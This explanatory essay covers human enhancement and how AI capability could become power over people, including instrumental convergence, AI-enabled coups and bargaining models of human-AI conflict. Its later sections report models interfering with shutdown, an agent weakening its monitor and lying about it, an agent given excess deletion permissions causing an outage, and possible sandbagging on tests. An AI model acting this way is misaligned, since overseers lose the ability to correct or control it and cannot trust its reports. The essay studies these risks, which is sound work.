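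An implant might instead take over part of the thinking. The ten-bit limit describes brains as they are, and Meister told Scientific American that the puzzle would shrink if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel. Nobody knows why they can't. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist outside the study, told the magazine that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can get around the limit. Today's implants are not designed to do so, since they read out intended movements. If an implant ever did get around the limit, the machine would do more of the thinking as it became faster, and it would get harder to say what the brain was still contributing.

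Progress in speed has been modest. Zheng and Meister cite a 2023 speech implant that reached 62 words a minute, and Neuralink reached 75 three years later. Convenience has improved more. Neuralink trained its decoders on over 50,000 hours of recordings, and some participants now spend ten minutes a week on calibration instead of ten minutes a day. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) predicts that pooling recordings from many people will reduce calibration time further within a decade. Musk promised in October 2026 that output would vastly exceed the fastest speech or typing "in a few years". If Zheng and Meister are right, implants will level off at about the speed of conversation, so the disagreement should not take long to settle.

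### Working with AI from the outside

Most people who combine their abilities with a machine's do it through a keyboard. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The result depended on which partner was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent.

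As an AI system improves, a person who checks its work can go from improving the results to making them worse, even if their own skill stays the same. Suppose a system diagnoses 90 out of 100 patients correctly and a doctor reviews its diagnoses. If the doctor catches half of the ten mistakes, the pair gains five correct diagnoses, but it loses that gain if the doctor also overrules five correct ones. If the system improves to 98, the same doctor, still catching half of the mistakes, adds only one correct diagnosis, and wrongly overruling two makes the pair less accurate than the system alone.

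The experiments in that review date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly involved weaker systems. Later tests with language models point the same way. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues tested 50 doctors on difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone beat the unaided doctors by 16 percentage points. Members of the public did worse in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), where Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people to diagnose invented medical scenarios. The models identified the condition in about 95 per cent of cases when given the full scenario. People using the same models managed less than 35 per cent, no better than people without them, often because they left out symptoms or ignored a correct suggestion.

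The pattern is similar in persuasion, though the study described here tested coaching more than teamwork. Hackenburg and colleagues trained elite debaters with an AI system in 2026, but the debaters still lost to it.

People contribute more when the work is long and its goal is unclear. At Google DeepMind in October 2026, staff still steered or contributed to most code changes. This is better evidence about current systems than any of the medical experiments, because it comes from real projects and strong models. But the human share was shrinking, since staff had delegated even less in April, and the agents may have been able to do more than staff chose to delegate.

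Chess suggests that people eventually stop improving on a machine's work in tasks with a clear measure of success. In 2005 two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs were better at managing the programs. Chess programs have since become so strong that a player who overrules one usually makes the move worse. A machine can't replace a person's knowledge of what they want, but the person can often share that knowledge easily. A patient who would rather keep the use of a hand than live two years longer has information that the best diagnostic system lacks, and can give it to the system in one sentence.

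### Copying a brain into a computer

Whole brain emulation would remove the biological half altogether. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes how it would work. Researchers first record neurons firing in a living brain and switch some on or off to see the effect. After death, they preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices under an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron and connection through the images to produce a wiring diagram, or connectome, and people correct its mistakes. Finally, researchers run a model of all the neurons on a computer, adjust it until its activity matches the recordings, and connect it to a robotic or simulated body.

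An emulation has to behave like the original for the same internal reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast it with a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer well. The model would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions. An emulation would either remember the holiday or report that it didn't.

Scientists have complete wiring diagrams for several adult fruit flies, and models of the roundworm *C. elegans* reproduce some of its behaviour. Large computer clusters have run simulations close to the size of a human brain, but with very simplified neurons. No method has yet recorded every spike from even 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Wiring diagrams are easier to get than recordings, but nobody knows how to work out from the wiring alone what each neuron does. It is also unclear how much detail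 an emulation needs. If hormones or individual proteins turn out to matter, the scans will have to capture those too.

The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm wiring diagram to about $100 for recent zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to map, and human neurons are bigger and harder to trace. A further thousandfold fall would reduce the total to the cost of a very large scientific project. AI tracing has driven much of the recent progress and may speed it up again. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so a human emulation in the next few years looks very unlikely.

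If brain emulation did work, an emulated person would be software and would share the machine advantages of speed and copying. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson expects a typical emulation, or "em", to run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. Someone who produced 10 bits a second in life would produce 10,000, without any change to how they think. A firm that needed a hundred good engineers could make copies of one. Hanson expects wages to fall until they barely cover an em's running costs, so that ordinary humans can no longer earn a living by working and have to live off what they own.

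Hanson assumed that emulations (ems) would arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, but other AI has developed faster, and ems would now enter a world full of AI agents that were never human. An em has to reproduce a brain faithfully, including the parts that control digestion and balance, while a company designing an AI system can include only what the job requires. The AI would therefore probably do more work with the same computing power. The scanning methods also need a dead brain, so someone who wants to keep up with machines this way must die first and hope that the copy counts as them.

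### Who would be enhanced first

Paralysed people are getting implants first, and not all of them are rich. In July 2026 a patient in Shanghai became the first person to receive a commercially approved implant, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026). Bradley (2026), in *China Just Beat Neuralink With A Commercial Brain Chip*, reports that China's NEO implant is moving towards health insurance cover. These devices restore abilities that most people already have, so they narrow a gap between humans. That would change only if implants far outperformed healthy hands and voices, which the ten-bit limit makes doubtful.

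Embryo selection goes first to parents who can pay for IVF and testing. Even an average gain of 7 IQ points could divide a society, because small shifts in an average have large effects at the extremes. Among children selected from ten embryos, an IQ above 145 would be three to four times as common as among otherwise similar children. If universities and employers recruit from that group, selected children would be heavily over-represented among their recruits, and could later give their own children the same start. Public funding could spread the benefit, as it has with IVF in some countries.

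Brain emulation could produce the most extreme inequality. Employers would want copies of the best workers, and Hanson expects most emulations to descend from fewer than a thousand people. Everyone else who had paid for a scan might find that nobody wanted to run it.

For now, the largest gap in power among people comes from access to AI. Hundreds of millions of people can use a good chatbot, but very few can set 10,000 agents to work on one problem, and the leading companies use their newest models themselves before selling them. People can gain this advantage without having surgery or waiting a generation. It is also much larger than the slight edge that 7 extra IQ points would give, because a person with a data centre can do in four days what a neighbour without one could not do in a lifetime.

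## How greater ability turns into power over others

Ability turns into power over people when it comes with access to things those people depend on, resources such as money, cooperation from others, or authority that those people accept. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in four days, but the proof gave them no power over anyone.

### From ability to influence

An AI system might plan the work of a container port better than any human manager. While it runs on a test computer, its plans affect nobody. To run the port, it needs access to the software that moves the cranes, resources such as computing time and money to hire lorries, and the cooperation of mechanics and customs officers, who do the jobs it can't. Once shipping companies and port staff treat its schedule as final, it also has authority, and can decide whose perishable cargo is left to spoil. Exporters then depend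 on it, even though it plans no better than it did on the test computer.

An advantage in ability can fail to bring power if it is smaller than it seemed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help a doctor who hasn't yet recognized the condition.

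Power over others can come mostly from authority and require no special ability. A judge can send a stronger and cleverer person to prison because police officers and guards accept the court's decision. An AI system that predicted every verdict correctly would not gain the power to imprison anyone from that ability alone.

An actor with one kind of influence can often use it to gain another. Money can pay for cooperation, and a persuasive message may get a password out of an engineer, so blocking one route protects people less if others stay open. Cooperation has been the hardest for rulers to do without, since nobody can collect taxes or guard a border alone. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that machines could replace people wholesale if they combined autonomy, generality and intelligence at the best human level or above. He wrote that existing systems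 lacked at least one of these, since some were capable but narrow and others were general but needed constant oversight. The agents of 2026 fit that description less well because they can work for days on a hard problem, though people still steer most of what they do.

### The gorilla analogy

A gorilla is several times stronger than a person, yet the survival of gorillas depends mostly on whether people clear their forests or hunt them. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. People can endanger gorillas without hating them, as when farmers clear forest to grow crops. Gorillas have no say in how people treat them, but their dependence can also turn out well. Mountain gorillas have recovered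 from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand because people chose to guard them.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for AI, claims that a smarter and better organised newcomer typically rebuilds a place to suit itself, in ways the original inhabitants can't undo. One exception was the Norse who reached North America around the year 1000. They had iron weapons and ocean-going ships, but they were few and far from their supplies, and they soon left.

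Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence explains human power. Human bodies and brains have changed little since before people had advanced technology, yet early humans could not decide the fate of other species as people do now. They attribute this power to accumulated knowledge and tools. If so, intelligence took tens of thousands of years to turn into power over gorillas. This delay is only mildly reassuring, because an AI system starts with much of humanity's written knowledge, and a company can make thousands of copies of the system.

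The main weakness of the gorilla analogy is that gorillas did not make humans. People try to choose what AI will want, test it and keep a switch for turning it off, and gorillas did none of this with early humans. Dogs are a better example of beings shaped to serve, and they have stayed loyal for thousands of years, but their breeders were always cleverer than they were.

Natural selection may be the closest case of a less intelligent process shaping a more intelligent being. It made sex pleasurable, which led people to reproduce, but people then invented contraception, which let them have the pleasure without reproducing. An AI system might likewise find a way to satisfy its training without doing what its makers intended. Unlike natural selection, however, a company can notice the problem and try again. So the gorilla analogy shows that a more capable species can end up controlling a less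 capable one's future, but it is little help in judging how likely this is when the less capable one designs the other.

### Limiting what capable systems may do

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capability may keep growing indefinitely, but think people can and should stop it from turning into power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. In their account, the usual fear about AI is that growing capability leads to power, and power leads to loss of control. They say people who fear superintelligence have largely given up on preventing the first step, and instead try to make sure that powerful systems will have the right goals.

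A bank hopes its cashiers are honest, but it also gives none of them the means to empty the vault alone. Computer security has the same rule, called least privilege, under which a program or person gets only the access the job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor would combine it with monitoring, automatic cut-outs that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and designs that let people reverse an AI system's actions. They doubt that having a person approve every decision would work, because the person either approves decisions without checking them or loses business to a competitor who skips the approvals. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it.

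They expect companies to keep such limits largely out of self-interest, with regulation where that fails. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. AI systems also have to prove reliable in small jobs before anyone trusts them with large ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off long before they let it run a factory.

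Adoption takes time as well. Factories needed about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge cases where this might not work. Social media companies faced little market pressure to make their recommendation systems safer, because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular algorithm. Their essay also leaves out military AI, which they say needs a deeper analysis. That is a large omission for a general theory of AI and power, since armed force is the most direct way to make people do things.

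*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. This is a stronger objection to the word "normal" than to the proposal to limit access. A more serious problem for the proposal is that a capable agent might look for a way around its limits and can talk to the person who sets its permissions, whereas a guard rail around a lathe works partly because the lathe can do neither.

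Evidence up to late 2026 gives mixed support to Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They claim that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI, which would make control much easier. But in the test by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone did better than doctors who could use it. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that charity is a poor test because people often give willingly, so their prediction may survive. Even if it does, it offers limited protection, because an engineer who gives an agent wider permissions to save an afternoon's work doesn't feel that this is against their interests.

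Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of people supervising machines fits Google DeepMind quite well, since staff there still steer or contribute to most code changes. But the share of changes they hand over fully to agents rose from 7.5 to 11.9 per cent between April and October 2026. That share would pass half in a little over four years if it kept rising by 4.4 percentage points every six months, or in about a year and a half if it kept growing by the same proportion. Two measurements are too few to show which is closer, and an AI company will adopt AI sooner than a hospital, but either pace would be much faster than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect for the economy as a whole.

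The outage that Amazon's agent Kiro caused supports the principle of least privilege, because Kiro could not have done the damage without permission to delete things. It also shows how easily companies neglect the principle, since even Amazon, which sells access controls to other companies, gave the agent too much access.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the *guide* that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself, which they thought was far off in 2025. It looks closer now that METR has tentatively attributed most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to its use of AI.

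In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) is also optimistic, mainly because he expects people to get many chances to correct their mistakes. He accepts Bostrom's claim that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that had decided to wipe them out, but he thinks Bostrom gives no good reason to believe a superintelligence is likely to form that goal.

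Agar thinks progress in AI will also supply the means of controlling it. He compares the problem to making batteries for electric cars. In 2016 nobody could sell a car that went 600 kilometres on one charge, but it was reasonable to plan on having one because batteries were steadily improving. He contrasts this with building a cage for a live tyrannosaur in the hope that somebody would invent time travel, which would not have been reasonable.

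Agar expects machines to become agents gradually. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name the city of Christchurch but could not plan a trip there. He calls such systems clumsy agents and thinks their early misdeeds will be obvious. If a cancer research computer formed the goal of giving people cancer, it might start recommending cigarettes and sunbeds to the staff, who would notice and fix it. He thinks more sophisticated agents would then develop under human guidance and restrain any dangerous ones.

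Agar was right about the batteries, since Tesla was selling a car with a range of over 600 kilometres by 2020. But anyone can check a car's range by driving it, whereas companies have no comparable test for whether a model that behaves well with little power would behave as well with a lot. Agar was also right that machine abilities would be uneven and that companies would get chances to correct them, but the corrections are harder than he expected. He imagined programmers rewriting the faulty lines of code, and nobody can read and edit a modern model that way. His cancer computer is also easy to detect because it doesn't hide its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, though they consider it an engineering problem that better detection can manage.

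Experts disagree about whether a serious AI failure would leave a second chance. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages much as spam filters do. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks an existential failure would allow no second attempt. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what current systems can do. Speakers differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes across the sample's 209 conclusions about existential risk. Evidence from deployed systems could therefore settle more of this dispute than moral argument would.

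### Does a machine's gain have to be a human loss?

If the limits fail and AI systems acquire great power, whether people lose power as a result depends on the kind of power. Some kinds are fixed in quantity, so whatever AI systems gain comes from somebody else. If machines vote 60 of a company's 100 shares, for example, people can vote at most 40. But the capacity to do things can grow on both sides, as in Bales's example of the cancer cure. Bales avoids the term "zero-sum" because a machine's gain and a person's loss may have no common unit.

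It also matters whether people care about their amount of power or their share of it. Suppose people control 90 of the world's 100 units of wealth. AI then increases the total to 1,000, and people control 200. They can buy more than twice as much food and medicine as before, but their share of wealth has fallen from 90 per cent to 20. This makes it harder for them to buy land in a crowded city or influence an election, because they have to compete with whoever holds the other 800.

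Bales accepts that a machine's power could still leave humans worse off. The machine might seek control over people to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off. This would make sense only if its abilities fell within what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone. A weaker system could not control people, and a much stronger one would gain little from their work and have little to fear from them. If abilities rise gradually, some system will probably pass through the zone. But the zone may not exist, since any machine able to overpower humans might also be able to ignore them.

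Even within the zone, a machine would have reason to use force only if it gained more that way than by trading. Countries usually buy what they want from each other, because war is expensive and the attacker may lose. People under attack would try to shut the machine down, with help from other AI systems. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even a machine with the wrong goals would probably cooperate with people or avoid them. This is most plausible while each side can hurt the other and has something the other wants. As the machine improved, people would have less to offer it and would pose less of a threat.

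A machine could also hurt people without controlling them, by taking things they need. This could happen at any level of ability above the minimum, not only in the Goldilocks zone. It depends mainly on how many resources the machine's goal requires. A trading system that gives advice on one sale within the next minute needs few, while one that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could use any amount. Many systems with modest goals might together have the same effect. Or people might keep the Earth while machines settled the rest of the galaxy. Bales counts that as disenfranchisement, because people would have no say in most of civilisation's future, but he leaves open whether it should worry anyone.

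He lists ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment:

- **Goals:** some AI systems pursue goals; some of those goals are very broad; people can't control them well enough to make them safe; and the goals give the systems a reason to seek power.
- **Position:** the systems are much more capable than people at relevant tasks; they outnumber people; and people willingly hand them power.
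- **Circumstances:** the Goldilocks zone exists; force works better than peaceful cooperation; and the systems seek power in ways that take it from others.

Multiplying the probabilities of the ten claims would understate the risk of disempowerment, because some of the claims are likely to be true together and disempowerment does not require all of them. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all ten were true would be about 11 per cent. In 2024 Bales thought the evidence for the claims was speculative, and he was sceptical about an AI takeover. The claims about ability and willing delegation look stronger after the events of 2026. The claim about broad goals matters most to his argument and is much harder to test.

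### Who gains when the machine obeys

A machine that never disobeys could still help a few people take power from everyone else. Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

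Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) warns that AI could replace the people who might refuse to take part in a coup. A head of state could deploy military systems loyal to him personally. A developer could hide a loyalty to itself in systems that governments then adopted. A small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan a takeover. In 2016, Agar similarly worried that malevolent owners were more dangerous than the machines themselves. He hoped that an AI with a good moral education would refuse to kill for its owner, as the officers in Moscow did.

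Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) predicts that a superintelligence would absorb power instead of granting it, so that even its owner would lose control. He defines meaningful control as being able to understand a system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency, and he argues that a superintelligence would make this essentially unattainable. People would be up against a system that is faster and better at strategy than they are, and competition would push companies to hand over more decisions.

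Aguirre also argues that a perfectly loyal superintelligence would be too fast and complex for its owner to direct meaningfully. An owner who can give each of 10,000 agents only a few dozen words of instruction already leaves nearly every decision to them. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that it would be hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to follow them. Ants in charge of humans could ask for sugar, but it is hard to see how they would give useful orders about a bank or a motorway.

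Owners might therefore gain power from AI for a while and then lose it to the AI. A coup would require systems very good at planning, hacking and controlling weapons, a level of ability well short of superintelligence. Aguirre's argument applies most clearly once no human can follow what the system is doing. Before then, the owner may be more like a general who doesn't understand everything the staff do but can still dismiss them.

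A comment published with *AI-enabled coups* describes how a human takeover could turn into an AI takeover. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power, and could not easily use other people to control it while it did so. An AI with goals of its own could then very easily take power for itself. If it handed power to the plotters as instructed, that would be some evidence that its training had worked, but they would get this evidence only after taking the risk.

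Obedient machines can already give their users a small advantage over other people. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports an experiment in which 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what price. Each agent had $100 to spend and haggled with the others in the company's messaging system, closing deals without consulting anyone.

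Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The price would therefore be about $5.13 higher with Opus selling to Haiku than with Haiku selling to Opus. The median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. Which model people had mattered more than the instructions they gave it. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference once Anthropic had adjusted for the higher asking prices of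 the people who did so.

The employees with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 favouring neither side. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku, even though Anthropic had shown participants the results of all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results from Opus and 11 their results from Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce.

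The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the models, and only 52 of them finished the survey. They were trading odds and ends with colleagues, so they had little reason to check closely for bad deals, and the market was not especially competitive. Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets, but the agents chose their own deals. If Opus agents also found better opportunities, the price differences may overstate their bargaining skill.

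Most of the deals probably left both sides better off, although one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. People usually protect themselves from bad deals by going elsewhere, but they have no reason to leave if every deal looks fair. Anthropic also supplied the agents on both sides and held the interviews in which people stated their lowest acceptable prices. A company in that position in a real market would know more about each negotiation than the buyer or the seller.

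## Why unequal and shifting power could lead to conflict

A machine that only does what its owner wants has no reason of its own for conflict with anyone. To have one, it would need a goal that human control interferes with. Several writers on AI have argued that companies could easily build such a machine by accident, because human control interferes with almost any goal.

### The case for expecting machines to seek power

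Suppose a shipping company has an AI system whose goal is to cut the fleet's fuel bill. The system can't do this if somebody switches it off, so staying on serves the goal. Money, computing time and access to the ships' engines would serve it too. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 pointed out that such things would help with many other goals, from curing cancer to winning at chess. They are *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues for the sake of something else. Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them, whatever their final goals were. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence.

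*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that, in certain environments, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. In a toy case, an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose any of nine others. Nobody knows what the agent values, so each outcome gets a reward drawn independently at random from the same distribution. Shutdown then has the highest reward one time in ten, and an agent that always picks the best outcome will stay on in the other nine cases. It does so because staying on offers more outcomes to choose from, not because it fears death.

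Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent's power in a state *s* is

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, *V*(*s*) is the total reward that the best plan starting from *s* would collect, and E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values each step compared with the one before. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 0.5, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in the best of nine outcomes has a power of 0.9, the average of the highest of nine draws.

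The theorem holds even if the rewards are not random. If ten different rewards are assigned to the ten outcomes in every possible way, shutdown gets the highest reward in only one assignment out of ten. Turner and colleagues proved that a similar argument works in many settings where one choice offers a copy of everything the other offers, plus something more. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended the result from perfect decision-makers to many imperfect ones. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that, for systems that learn by trial and error, the prediction holds only insofar as the finished system optimises its training reward.

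### From staying on to taking over

A machine that prefers to stay on does not necessarily threaten anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents which care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that there is a wide gap between finding power useful and taking it from others. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing not only that power is useful to machines, but that they would pursue it so far that people permanently lost theirs.

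Thorstad also objects to counting outcomes. He imagines engineers replacing the single shutdown outcome with many harmless ones, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 91 outcomes and staying at work has nine, the agent in the toy calculation prefers Dreamland 91 times in 100. If this worked on a real machine, the danger would be easy to remove. More plausibly, the machine would value all the sheep-counting outcomes about equally, in which case the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what it would do.

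His last objection concerns where goals come from. If someone would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her, swapping those two preferences would produce a robber, but the person's values are not just luck. Upbringing did much to shape them, and training might do the same for a machine's goals. This objection weakens the theorem more than the others do, because companies don't choose their models' goals at random.

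How reassuring it is depends on how well training works. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model could recognise a clearly immoral plan when asked about it, but weaker evidence of what an agent will do without being asked, hours into a difficult job, when a shortcut is less obviously wrong.

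The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad summarises, also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But he doubts that this gives them a reason to disempower people, since having fewer agents to deal with might reduce their options. He concludes that nobody can show that machines will seek power in a troubling way without making substantial assumptions about their goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may predict little, because one often can't tell which of an agent's options brings more power without knowing its goals. For instance, it is hard to say whether owning a newspaper or a shipping line would bring more power. The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would be useful for almost any goal.

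In a 2019 article, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the simpler objection that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. They argued that people have that wish because they descend from primates that competed for rank, and that machines have no such ancestors. This is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to share human ambitions, but it does not apply to the agent in the toy case, which stays on nine times in ten without wishing to dominate.

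### Over-persistence or a drive for power

Suppose an agent correcting a company's customer records enters another organisation's system without permission to get the details it needs, then finishes the job. A second agent takes a routine instruction to make a program run faster as permission to weaken the software that monitors it, then falsely denies doing so. Either agent might be seeking power, or it might just be too persistent.

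An over-persistent agent bypasses access restrictions to finish its task and has no further use for that access once the task is done. An agent with a drive for power would acquire access and money that the task did not require, and would try to keep them afterwards. Entering an outside system in the course of a job fits over-persistence reasonably well. The false denial is harder to classify, since an agent could lie either to hide a shortcut or to protect a longer plan.

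In experiments, it is also hard to tell why a model resists shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a test in which some leading models interfered with an explicit shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. The paper also cites work in which models acted to preserve a different model, which is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. In the paper's own experiment, a small model had to choose between "keep" and "stop" in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper warns that choosing "keep" does not show a motive of self-preservation. Conflicting instructions are another possible cause. An agent told to complete ten problems can't both finish them and allow the shutdown if it learns after the seventh that its computer is about to shut down.

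Comparing agents that are halfway through a job with agents that have finished could help separate these explanations. If resistance to shutdown disappears when the work is done, over-persistence is the likelier cause. *ShutdownMod* (2026) should make such comparisons easier, since its method turns any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that substantially more evidence is needed to show that resistance to shutdown will lead to catastrophe.

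The models that interfered with the shutdown mechanism are evidence against the view that an agent without ambitions will stay within its limits. Too much persistence at a task is enough to bring an agent into conflict with the people supervising it, at least until the task ends. How serious the conflict gets depends on how much the agent can do and how long its task lasts, and some tasks, such as keeping a company profitable, never end.

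### Equality as a reason for restraint

Even if machines and people had lasting conflicts of interest, they might leave each other alone out of fear. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal because the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. He thought this equality leads rivals to fight when there is no common authority, because they have equal hopes of winning. But it also gives everyone, including the strongest, a reason to accept such an authority, because nobody can stay safe for long through strength alone.

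Even the strongest person is vulnerable while asleep, and so has a reason to accept a common authority that protects everyone. An AI system running as thousands of copies in several countries has no equivalent of sleep. If people could not seriously threaten it, it would lack that reason to accept a common authority.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought people ought to treat them gently but would owe them no justice, and the creatures could have no property. Hume saw justice as a set of conventions that people keep because everyone gains from everyone else's restraint. These conventions have no purpose where one side gains nothing from the other's restraint. People are the stronger party in Hume's example,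 but they would be the weaker party in relation to a sufficiently capable machine, hoping for gentle treatment.

Many philosophers reject Hume's conclusion because it seems to deny justice to those who most need it. But it is harder to dismiss as a prediction of how the strong behave when nothing restrains them.

### Why rivals fight when a deal would be better

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that because war destroys things, two rational enemies could always do better by agreeing on what each would probably get from a war and not fighting it. He asked what prevents such agreements. His argument suggests that inequality itself is not the danger, although Hobbes and Hume make it sound as though it is. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies Fearon's bargaining model to people and AI systems of roughly human ability.

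Suppose humans and a machine dispute resources worth 100. The machine has a 0.3 chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The machine can expect 30 − 10 = 20 from war, and humans can expect 70 − 10 = 60. Any deal that gives the machine between 20 and 40 is therefore better for both sides than fighting. The width of this range, 20, equals their combined losses from fighting. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* shows that such a range exists whatever each side's chance of winning, as long as fighting causes losses.

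Inequality changes the terms of the deal but does not cause a war. If the machine's chance of winning were 0.9 and stayed there, it would expect 80 from fighting and humans would expect nothing. Both would accept any peaceful deal that gave the machine between 80 and 100 and left humans the rest, at most 20.

Bargaining can fail when the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose humans still put the machine's chance at 0.3, but the machine puts it at 0.6. The machine now expects 50 from a war and will accept no less, while humans will offer no more than 40. With these costs, no deal is possible whenever the machine's estimate of its chance exceeds the humans' estimate by more than 20 percentage points.

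Goldstein thinks people and machines are especially likely to disagree about who would win a war. Nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory, and there has never been a war between them to learn from. Each side may also gain by bluffing. Many people assume that AI systems will always be docile, and someone certain that humans would win sees no reason to bargain. Goldstein's proposed remedies include better tests of the abilities that would matter in a conflict. These tests help only if the results reflect an AI's real abilities, and an AI that expected to bargain might do badly on purpose.

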